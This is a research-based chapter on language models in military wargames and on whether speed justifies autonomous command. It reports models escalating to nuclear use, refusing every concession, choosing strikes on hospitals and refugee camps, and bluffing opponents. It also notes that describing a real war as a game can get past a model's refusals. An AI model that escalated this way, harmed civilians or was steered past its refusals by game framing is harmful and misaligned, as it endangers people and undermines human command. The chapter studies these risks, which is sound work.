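Researchers can check whether real models behave like the invented AI admiral who accepts too many civilian deaths. Since 2024 they have put language models in charge of countries in wargames, simulated conflicts where players make decisions and a set of rules or an umpire determines the results. The US Air Force's planning experiments measured how well software carries out a task set by someone else, but in a wargame the model also decides how much force to use. Most models have escalated readily, partly because of how the games are designed.

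### The games of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model run all eight invented countries in each simulation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. Each model played ten games that began in peacetime, ten that began after an invasion and ten that began after a cyberattack.

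The researchers scored every action, giving −2 points for a conciliatory act, 4 for military posturing, 28 for a violent attack and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, even in peacetime, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation by the end. In the peacetime game, GPT-3.5 escalated the most, from an average of about 10 points per country per day to 26. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict these jumps.

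GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. Strikes made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent of those taken by GPT-4-Base, which once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is good evidence that a developer's later training can make a model much more restrained. It also suggests that removing that training would make a model far more dangerous.

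Unlike those games, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. Its 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, each advising the American president. In the scenario, a crowd of Chinese militia boats faces an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. After each team's first move, a new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team then made its second move. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each set-up. In each run, one model wrote a whole team's discussion.

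The models often chose as the experts did. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9. By that count, GPT-4o, the newest model, was the least like the experts. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other, which makes these models poor substitutes for a group of advisers who argue. Describing all the simulated advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

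The human teams escalated too. After opening with conciliatory actions, they still took aggressive ones in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The difference between the human teams and GPT-4 is within the margin of error. After an aggressive opening, nearly every team, human or AI, was aggressive again. The study therefore supports only the claim that some models are more aggressive than human experts in a game where the experts are already fairly aggressive.

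### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The strategy professor Kenneth Payne ran the fullest test of newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a set of 21 crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself.

The models led two invented nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move.

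| Share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of battlefield nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won when the game had no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won when the game had a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

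Payne counts battlefield nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That may be too high, because his escalation ladder ranks threatening an all-out attack above actually using a small nuclear weapon. A side that went straight to the threat therefore seems to be counted as having used one. Even so, the models usually discussed small nuclear weapons as one tool among others and showed little sign of the taboo against nuclear use that has held since 1945.

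All-out war happened three times, and Gemini deliberately chose it once. In his main text, Payne attributes the other two cases to simulated accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's lesser actions, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game, however badly it was losing. At most, a model tried to calm a crisis by using less force. In the strait, the government might want to accept a ceasefire that left the mines half cleared, but an adviser that behaved like these models would probably never suggest it.

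On Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale, GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took its opponent's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a navy that had seen a model behave well in a month of calm exercises would have reason to worry about giving it an urgent deadline.

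The same games contain the best evidence of the models' abilities. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move missed by an average of only 85 points. Claude also bluffed sensibly, doing what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, then going further than announced in most of its more serious moves.

The game's instructions encouraged the deception, although Payne describes it as spontaneous. Each model had to rate its opponent's credibility and state its intention separately from its action. The results are good evidence that models can bluff and read an opponent, but weaker evidence that they would do so without such instructions. They still count against the view that language models can't reason about war at all.

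### Threats and strikes

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short questions instead of long games. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

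Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its crisis answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could help make nuclear threats seem normal.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and it looks far more dangerous in Payne's, partly because his games gave it more chances to use nuclear weapons. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in more than a quarter of games that long. The rest of the difference probably comes from having a live opponent and a losing position, which a single question lacks. Neither figure measures a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons that would hold in any crisis.

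The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, because the answers seemed to draw on those policies. A quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed for China, for instance, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

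### Five answers to one question

Apart from their readiness to escalate, the models are inconsistent, which would trouble a commander even if every answer were mild. In the same benchmark, models gave five matching answers to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a commander who asked the same question twice might get a warning the first time and a nuclear threat the second.

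The 43 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would produce five matching answers only 44 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the options between runs and used a setting that lets a model's answers vary at random. No experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would have been more consistent.

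Models are inconsistent even without multiple-choice options. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had five older models write their advice in their own words. The answers differed in meaning as well as phrasing, and GPT-4's varied most. The models were more consistent when responding to a specific incident than when advising on the crisis as a whole. That fits the idea of giving software narrow tasks, since a strategic commander has to answer the broad question.

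A consistent model can still give dangerous advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

### Hospitals on the menu

Whether a model escalates a conflict is a separate question from whether it obeys the law of war. The main evidence on unlawful attacks comes from Drinkall, who adapted the design of the 2024 escalation study and ran 90 simulated crises. In each crisis, copies of one model again ran six invented countries, and each country chose up to three of 30 actions per turn for 14 turns. Drinkall tested three models in 30 runs each, with ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

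Five of the 30 actions were unlawful strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one of them in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. The region made little difference to these results.

A single run could contain up to 252 actions, and choosing at random would have aimed about 42 of them at civilian targets. Llama, the worst of the three models, averaged between three and four such actions per run, so the models avoided hospitals and refugee camps most of the time. But the law doesn't allow a navy to bomb even a few hospitals, and an officer who chose to do so would face trial.

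Drinkall also estimated the harm from each strike on a civilian site or a site with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station. The average rose from about 17 expected deaths per strike in the early turns to 28 in the late turns. These estimates are based on a handful of past attacks, so they are useful only for comparison. The trend resembles the decline in the AI admiral's standards between January and June, and a short acceptance test might miss it.

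The set-up probably made the models look worse. Half of the options were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged attacks, and no human officers played for comparison.

### One navy, many models

AI models differ in how they behave in a crisis, so a navy that tests one can't assume the result holds for the rest. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs and found a significant difference in crisis behaviour for 27 of the 28 pairs. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or strike in 23 per cent of its answers, while ERNIE 4.5, also Chinese, did so in 8 per cent.

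A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor guide to its advice on other questions. Gemini usually recommended restraint in a crisis, but it rejected cooperation on arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. The models barely differed on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, since they nearly always advised against it.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's country of origin affects its behavior. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study built around a dispute between allies over Greenland, reports systematic differences between Chinese and Western models. Jensen and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion because the models most and least inclined to choose nuclear options in their test were all developed in China.

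Drinkall argues that buying a model for military planning means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If a government left that choice to its purchasing office, or let a supplier replace the model in a routine update, its headquarters could start treating civilians differently without anyone having decided on the change.

### What the games put in

Some of this behaviour results from how the experiments were designed. In the Greenland game, wording that primed the models for coercion made all eight escalate more, while wording that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. The game counted harsh statements and leaving the alliance as escalation, so the result is more about diplomacy than violence.

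The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the winning move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some of the models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allies using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice.

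Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. When the strike was a move in a game, all nine models played. Wargames may therefore partly measure how models play games, and a model that would refuse a real order to launch a strike might still launch one in a game. Someone could also get around a model's refusals by describing a real war as a game.

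Under Payne's rules, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scoring also gave any player trying to win a reason to escalate, whatever its attitude to nuclear war. His briefing described one of the two leaders as cunning, unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the bluffing may have been acting. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, but this doesn't address the incentive to escalate for territory.

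A fixed list of options can keep models from giving better answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 per cent of crisis answers. On arms control, where the original options were only yes and no, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

Nobody dies in a wargame, whether the players are humans or models. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences. But the countries had names like Red and Purple, and a model trained on much of the internet may well have identified the scenario as an exercise.

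The training text may matter too. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models learned this imbalance. Payne points to Cold War strategists who treated small nuclear weapons as usable. Fiction could have the same effect, since both sides rarely back down early in a thriller. These explanations are guesses, and testing them properly would require training otherwise identical models on different texts.

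For these reasons, the percentages can't be used to forecast what an AI commander would do in a real war. The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because a real headquarters would also have to write the model's instructions, define success and list the options. Its staff might not know which phrase had led the model to recommend a strike.

### What has been repeated on models of 2026?

AI labs replace models faster than researchers can study them. Nobody seems to have published a rerun, with models released in 2026, of the 2024 wargames, Drinkall's simulations or Payne's tournament. Later studies have tested some of the same tendencies in other ways.

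| Finding | Evidence from models released in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models recommend nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use | One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Coercive wording makes models more escalatory | Several, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| The same prompt can bring different answers | One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the steadiest in its group |
| Models differ from each other | Several |
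| Models sometimes choose civilian targets | None |
| Models refuse every concession and escalate near a deadline | None |

Newer models may well behave better, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the first escalation study, GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5. In the game with human experts, the newer GPT-4o turned aggressive after a conciliatory opening more often than GPT-4 did, although that difference could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened all-out nuclear attack in most of Payne's games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 may be more restrained, or the benchmark may have been an easier test. Researchers would need to run both models through the same game to find out.

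## Does the speed of war force states to hand command to machines?

A government could know that its AI escalates too readily and still put it in command, if it believed that human commanders were too slow to win. The argument from speed depends only on machines being fast and rivals being willing to use them, even if the machines lack good judgement or any right to decide.

### The argument and its advocates

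1. AI shortens the time a military needs to notice something, decide what to do and act.
2. The slower side loses.
3. Once software does the rest of the work, people are the slowest part.
4. At least one rival will take the people out.
5. A state that wants to avoid defeat must therefore take them out too.

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain popularized the argument in 2017 under the name "hyperwar". They expect AI to bring "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has traditionally required. According to NSI's summary of a talk they gave to a Pentagon programme, the time needed for Boyd's decision cycle could fall almost to zero. Husain had a commercial interest in AI as chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company (C4ISRNET, 2017).

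CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2017 that some thinkers in the Chinese military also expected a battlefield "singularity", after which human thought could no longer keep pace with combat. Paul Scharre, an American analyst and author of several books on military AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might take several decades to reach that point.

Vendors make the case more urgently. Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, warns in its policy paper *Agentic Warfare* of entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset" and losing the advantage to China.

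Few of these advocates fully accept the conclusion that the speed of war forces states to hand command to machines. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, call for safer AI whose reasoning people can follow, which suggests they expect people to check it. Scale AI wants more human judgement wherever an action is lethal, politically sensitive or likely to escalate a war. The April 2026 targeting doctrine says only that speed "may require" full autonomy one day. The strong form of the argument is still worth testing, because a government under pressure might follow it further than these advocates do.

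### Where the minutes go

Suppose a missile battery has moved along the far shore of the strait and the admiral wants to destroy it. With invented times, the operation might look like this:

| Step | Staff without AI | Staff with AI | AI without the admiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the launchers | 3 hours | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Draft and compare plans | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Admiral decides | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | None |
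| Destroyer moves into range | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Missile flies to the target | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 7 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

AI saves nearly five hours here, and removing the admiral saves another fifteen minutes. The ship is the slowest part. A rival with no human commanders would still have to wait for its ships, so it would gain much less from removing the commanders than from having good software.

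The result changes if the destroyer is already in range. The operation then takes 45 minutes with the admiral and 30 without, so launchers that can pack up and leave in 40 minutes would escape only if the admiral is involved. Such cases will become more common as militaries station more weapons within reach of their targets. But the admiral could also avoid the delay by approving the target in advance, on condition that nothing else has moved in beside it.

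The claim that the slower side loses is also too general. Speed helps when an opportunity is about to pass, but it can do harm when the decision is bad. Germany's war plan in 1914 depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly thought that France might stay out and wanted to send the whole army east. The plan had been built for speed and left him no alternative. His chief of staff, Moltke's nephew, told him that nobody could improvise a deployment of that size. The army went west through Belgium, which brought Britain into a war that Germany lost.

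President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. Many of them favoured an air strike at first, but he chose a naval blockade. He later said that a decision in the first day would probably have been less prudent. The six days were useful mainly because they gave people time to change their minds about what they were willing to risk, even if an AI adviser might have found the blockade option in a minute.

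### Aegis and Patriot

In air and missile defence, the argument from speed is correct. A sea-skimming missile comes over a frigate's radar horizon at roughly 25 kilometres. It arrives in about a minute and a half if it flies just below the speed of sound, and in about 25 seconds at three times the speed of sound. Several missiles at once would overwhelm a crew that had to discuss each one.

Navies accepted automated firing decades ago. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes the degrees of automation available in Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. In most settings, the software tracks targets and prepares a shot, but a person must act before anything fires. In the Auto-Special setting, Aegis fires by itself at anything that meets its criteria unless the crew stops it. The ship's officers set these criteria by specifying which combinations of speed, height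 and direction count as a threat.

By the time someone switches on that setting, people have made most of the important decisions. A government has sent the ship to the strait, an admiral has given it a station, and the captain has judged that the danger justifies automatic fire. The navy has delegated the use of force to Aegis but kept command, so Aegis can't attack the battery that launched the missile or decide that the tankers are no longer worth protecting.

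That division doesn't prevent disasters. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003:

- On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, received no friendly identification signal from the plane, and fired. Both airmen died.
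- On 2 April Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. After the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A headquarters now ordered one battery to make its launchers ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, Scharre writes, it fired as soon as they were. The missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The crew could decide whether to fire at the Tornado, but the system's classification of the aircraft and the short time available left them little choice. Nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18, and the person who gave the order apparently meant it as a preparatory step.

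Much of the fault lay in the criteria that people had set. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for recognising that type of missile were based on threats found anywhere in the world, although the battery faced only Iraq's. Iraq's air force didn't fly during the invasion, so nearly everything in the air was friendly. A commander could have used that fact to narrow the criteria before the first shot, but the software had no way to take it into account.

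The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot batteries. This created millions of chances for a mistake, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone. The board also found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Removing the automation would also have led to deaths, probably more than its mistakes caused.

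Automatic defence shows that people can hand split-second decisions to machines and remain in command. They command by choosing the machines' settings, which takes skill, and the people who chose the settings in 2003 had not fully learned that skill.

### From seconds to days

The decisions in the strait differ in how much a human delay would cost. These are rough guesses again:

| Decision | Time before it is too late | Time a person needs with good software | Would removing the person help? |
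|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile | 25 to 90 seconds | 10 seconds or more for each missile | Yes |
| Fire on a fast boat | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | When many come at once |
| Move escorts to meet an attack by 200 drones | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Perhaps |
| Reroute a convoy around new mines | 2 hours | 10 minutes | Hardly |
| Strike the mainland batteries | 12 hours | 2 hours for ministers | Hardly |
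| Accept a ceasefire | 3 days | 1 day | No |

The third row is the strongest case for handing command to machines because of speed. Two hundred drones could attack in waves and change their plan every minute, faster than staff could brief the admiral on each wave. Letting software move the frigates would be a limited form of autonomous command, but a navy that refused to allow it might lose ships.

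But the software could do that job within limits the admiral had set an hour earlier, such as which waters to avoid and which tankers to protect first. Speed is a reason to delegate more widely at the tactical level and for short periods at the operational level. It is almost no reason to let software choose the aims, since hardly any decision about aims has to be made in ten minutes.

Annett and Giordano want to build on this kind of delegation in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue, as they do elsewhere, that approval of each strike comes too late to matter. Approval of every step, they add, would lose the advantage of speed. They propose writing the commander's intent into the software beforehand. They describe the software's behaviour as a spectrum of slow and fast components. The slow ones hold lasting elements such as policy and the purpose of the mission,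 and the fast ones hold reactions to local events. Like a stereo equaliser, a set of weights preserves the slow components and turns the fast ones up or down as conditions change.

This is a more sensible response to speed than removing people, but the mathematics is mostly a metaphor so far. Annett and Giordano don't explain how an engineer would measure the frequency of a commander's intent, and they report no test. The scheme also assumes that the intent stays valid while the software runs. If the government opens talks with the other side during that time, the weights chosen earlier are wrong, and a person has to notice.

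Speed is dangerous in its own right when both sides have it. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre worries about accidents that unfold faster than people can intervene. Stock markets have already had such accidents. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour, largely because trading programs were reacting to each other. Regulators responded by extending rules that pause trading automatically. No exchange can halt both sides in a war, and Scharre asked in an interview with Rodriguez how anyone would end a war "that's happening at superhuman speeds".

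### Launch authority given in advance

If the speed of war forces states to hand command to machines anywhere, it should do so with nuclear weapons, because leaders may have to make a strategic decision as quickly as a tactical one. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that or less. After the launch is detected and the president is reached, only a few minutes may remain. An enemy might also hope to kill the leaders first, so that nobody could order a reply.

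During the Cold War, the United States dealt with the problem of speed by authorizing military officials in advance to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower approved the instructions in the late 1950s for cases where an attack left no time to reach the president or communications had failed. His successors kept versions of them.

Such instructions proved difficult to write well. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describe a plan in force until 1968 that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought this dangerous, and in October 1968 he approved narrower instructions. For years, the only safeguard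 against the plan's wording had been that the officers holding it could have asked whether the president really wanted to destroy China over a Soviet accident. A machine that carried out the plan exactly would have been a worse choice than those officers, although a current language model might well have flagged the same problem.

### Perimeter and Petrov

The Soviet Union went closer to automation with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on people who had worked on it. As he and other researchers reconstruct it, the system worked in this order:

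1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched it on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to act, they launched special rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles.

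Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter with no officers in the bunker and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a former officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command, argued that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

The account depends heavily on the memories of a few insiders, and some Russian reports have claimed that Perimeter can run fully automatically. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still in service. Nobody outside Russia can confirm whether the upgraded system still has officers, or what they do. If it has none, Russia already lets a machine decide whether to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike, under conditions its leaders set beforehand.

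People who argue for keeping a person in such systems usually cite Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar had found nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

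A calculation supports him. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, and the new system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. An alarm would then be false about 99 times out of 100. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, the odds in favour of a false alarm rise to about 10,000 to 1.

Software could do that calculation faster than Petrov, but it would need the system's false alarm rate, which nobody knew after only about a year of service. Petrov doubted the equipment itself, though he later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. An AI trained on the satellite's data might have learned to treat its warnings as reliable, since there had been no nuclear attacks and few false alarms.

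The story is weaker evidence for human control than its popularity suggests. Petrov's job was to report the warning, and other people would still have had to decide whether to launch. He had trained as an engineer, and he also thought his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have reported the alarm as genuine. If he was right, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty. A good safeguard would have been a person or program assigned to look for reasons the alarm might be false.

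### Promises about AI and nuclear launch

Governments have promised more about AI in nuclear launch than about any other part of command. The promises differ in how much they cover.

| Text | Date | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statement | 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
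| Biden and Xi | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision, which needs positive human action | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would be binding, but not yet law |

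Because of the word "informing", the 2022 statement covers the warning and the options that leaders receive as well as the final decision, although it leaves each government to judge which actions are critical. If an AI reported five incoming missiles, ranked the possible responses and gave the president six minutes, a president who picked one would satisfy the promise that Biden and Xi made, even though the AI had done nearly everything leading up to the decision.

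According to Liang, the Senate committee's clause would categorically ban using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The clause does not cover nuclear targeting. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

At the United Nations, most nuclear powers refused to endorse a rule that resembles their own promises. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear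 weapons state opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so by this account it abstained.

Three of the nine had promised in 2022 not to let AI launch missiles, so it would be wrong to conclude that the nine want this. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers whole systems instead of decisions. It also opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement no nuclear power likes to endorse. The United States also objects to the forum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the U.S. delegation's warning against "creating a global governance regime", which was about a broader resolution on military AI. That resolution passed by 167 to 5, and Britain and France did not vote against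 it.

In October 2026 the United States told a UN committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. In November about 100 countries backed rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. It also reports that the conference agreed only to keep talking for up to two years. The same month another committee passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over Western opposition. CNews, a Russian technology site, notes that the resolution excludes military uses.

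The strongest support for keeping nuclear weapons under human control comes from countries that have none. Mexico has continued its effort, and *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that its foreign minister described an initiative to keep AI from ever deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. On 4 December, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep all of theirs under human control, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, ETV Bharat reported.

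### When both sides would rather hold back

Two rivals could both prefer a world in which people stay in command and still end up without it. Suppose each state scores the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers being better:

| | Rival keeps people in command | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| We keep people in command | 10 | 0 |
| We remove them | 7 | 4 |

If one state keeps its commanders, the other does better by keeping its own, because it gets 10 rather than 7. But a state that keeps its commanders gets 0 if its rival removes them. On these numbers, keeping them is the better choice only if the chance that the rival does the same is above four in seven, or about 57 per cent. Fear alone could therefore lead both states to remove their commanders, even though both would prefer that neither did.

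If removing people first brought a decisive advantage, the 7 would be a 12. Trust would then no longer help, because each side would do better by automating no matter what the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the PLA Daily contributor feared in 2020.

The actual numbers depend on how much a faster side would gain. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* casts doubt on the promised advantage of dominating AI first, and compares the technology to electricity and the railway, which many countries could use. The table of minutes in the strait also suggests that handing command to machines would add little, since most of the gain came from software that left the admiral in command.

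States can also reduce the danger of being slower than an opponent. If a force can survive a faster opponent's first strike, the 0 might become a 3, and keeping people in command is then the better choice whenever the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to show restraint. A country whose nuclear missiles are safe on submarines can retaliate the next day, so its president doesn't have to decide within six minutes whether to believe a satellite warning. AI might weaken that protection by helping navies find submarines, and a government could start to rush its decisions merely because it suspected this had happened.

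It is hard for states to trust that their rivals keep humans in command. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether the officer at a console reads the orders or only forwards them, and a rival could switch a system from one mode to the other in a moment. Governments have to guess from what the other side publishes. PLA Daily's steady insistence on human commanders should reassure Washington a little. American opposition at the UN probably worries Beijing, as does the US president's statement to the UN, reported by CNews, that his country was far ahead in AI and meant to stay there. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, lists rivalry and uneven commitments among the limits of the 2025 resolution.

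Some of the fear also has a commercial source. Scale AI, which writes that the PLA is already moving towards war at machine speed, sells products meant to counter that threat. Its claim may still be true, but Lim's count of Chinese articles suggests that the PLA is adopting AI software while keeping human commanders.

The Cold War offers some evidence that fear of a rival need not drive states to hand command to machines. The Soviet planners who rejected a fully automatic Perimeter had no agreement with Washington about automation and trusted the Americans very little. They seem to have kept officers in the bunker to protect their own country, because a nuclear war started by a machine's mistake would have destroyed the Soviet Union too.

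## What would have to change before autonomous command became acceptable?

Soviet planners kept officers in the Perimeter bunker because they didn't trust a machine with the decision to launch. Governments may trust later machines more. Most objections to autonomous command imply a condition for accepting it that a government could test.

| Condition | How to test it | Could better AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
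| The AI does well over campaigns lasting months | Long exercises, with human admirals doing the same job | Yes |
| It stays within its authority | Trials in which breaking a limit would win the battle | Yes |
| It holds up against an enemy who has studied it | A hostile team with a copy of the software and months to prepare | Perhaps |
| A person or state answers for every order | Pick orders at random and question whoever is answerable | No |
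| A legislature has authorised it and can take the authority back | Recall the AI in the middle of an exercise | No |
| Rivals keep to rules that others can check | Observe what their forces do | No |

The conditions marked "No" concern authority, answerability and other governments' conduct, which a cleverer machine doesn't change.

### Campaigns that last for months

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks and times human experts on most of them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80 per cent of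 the time.

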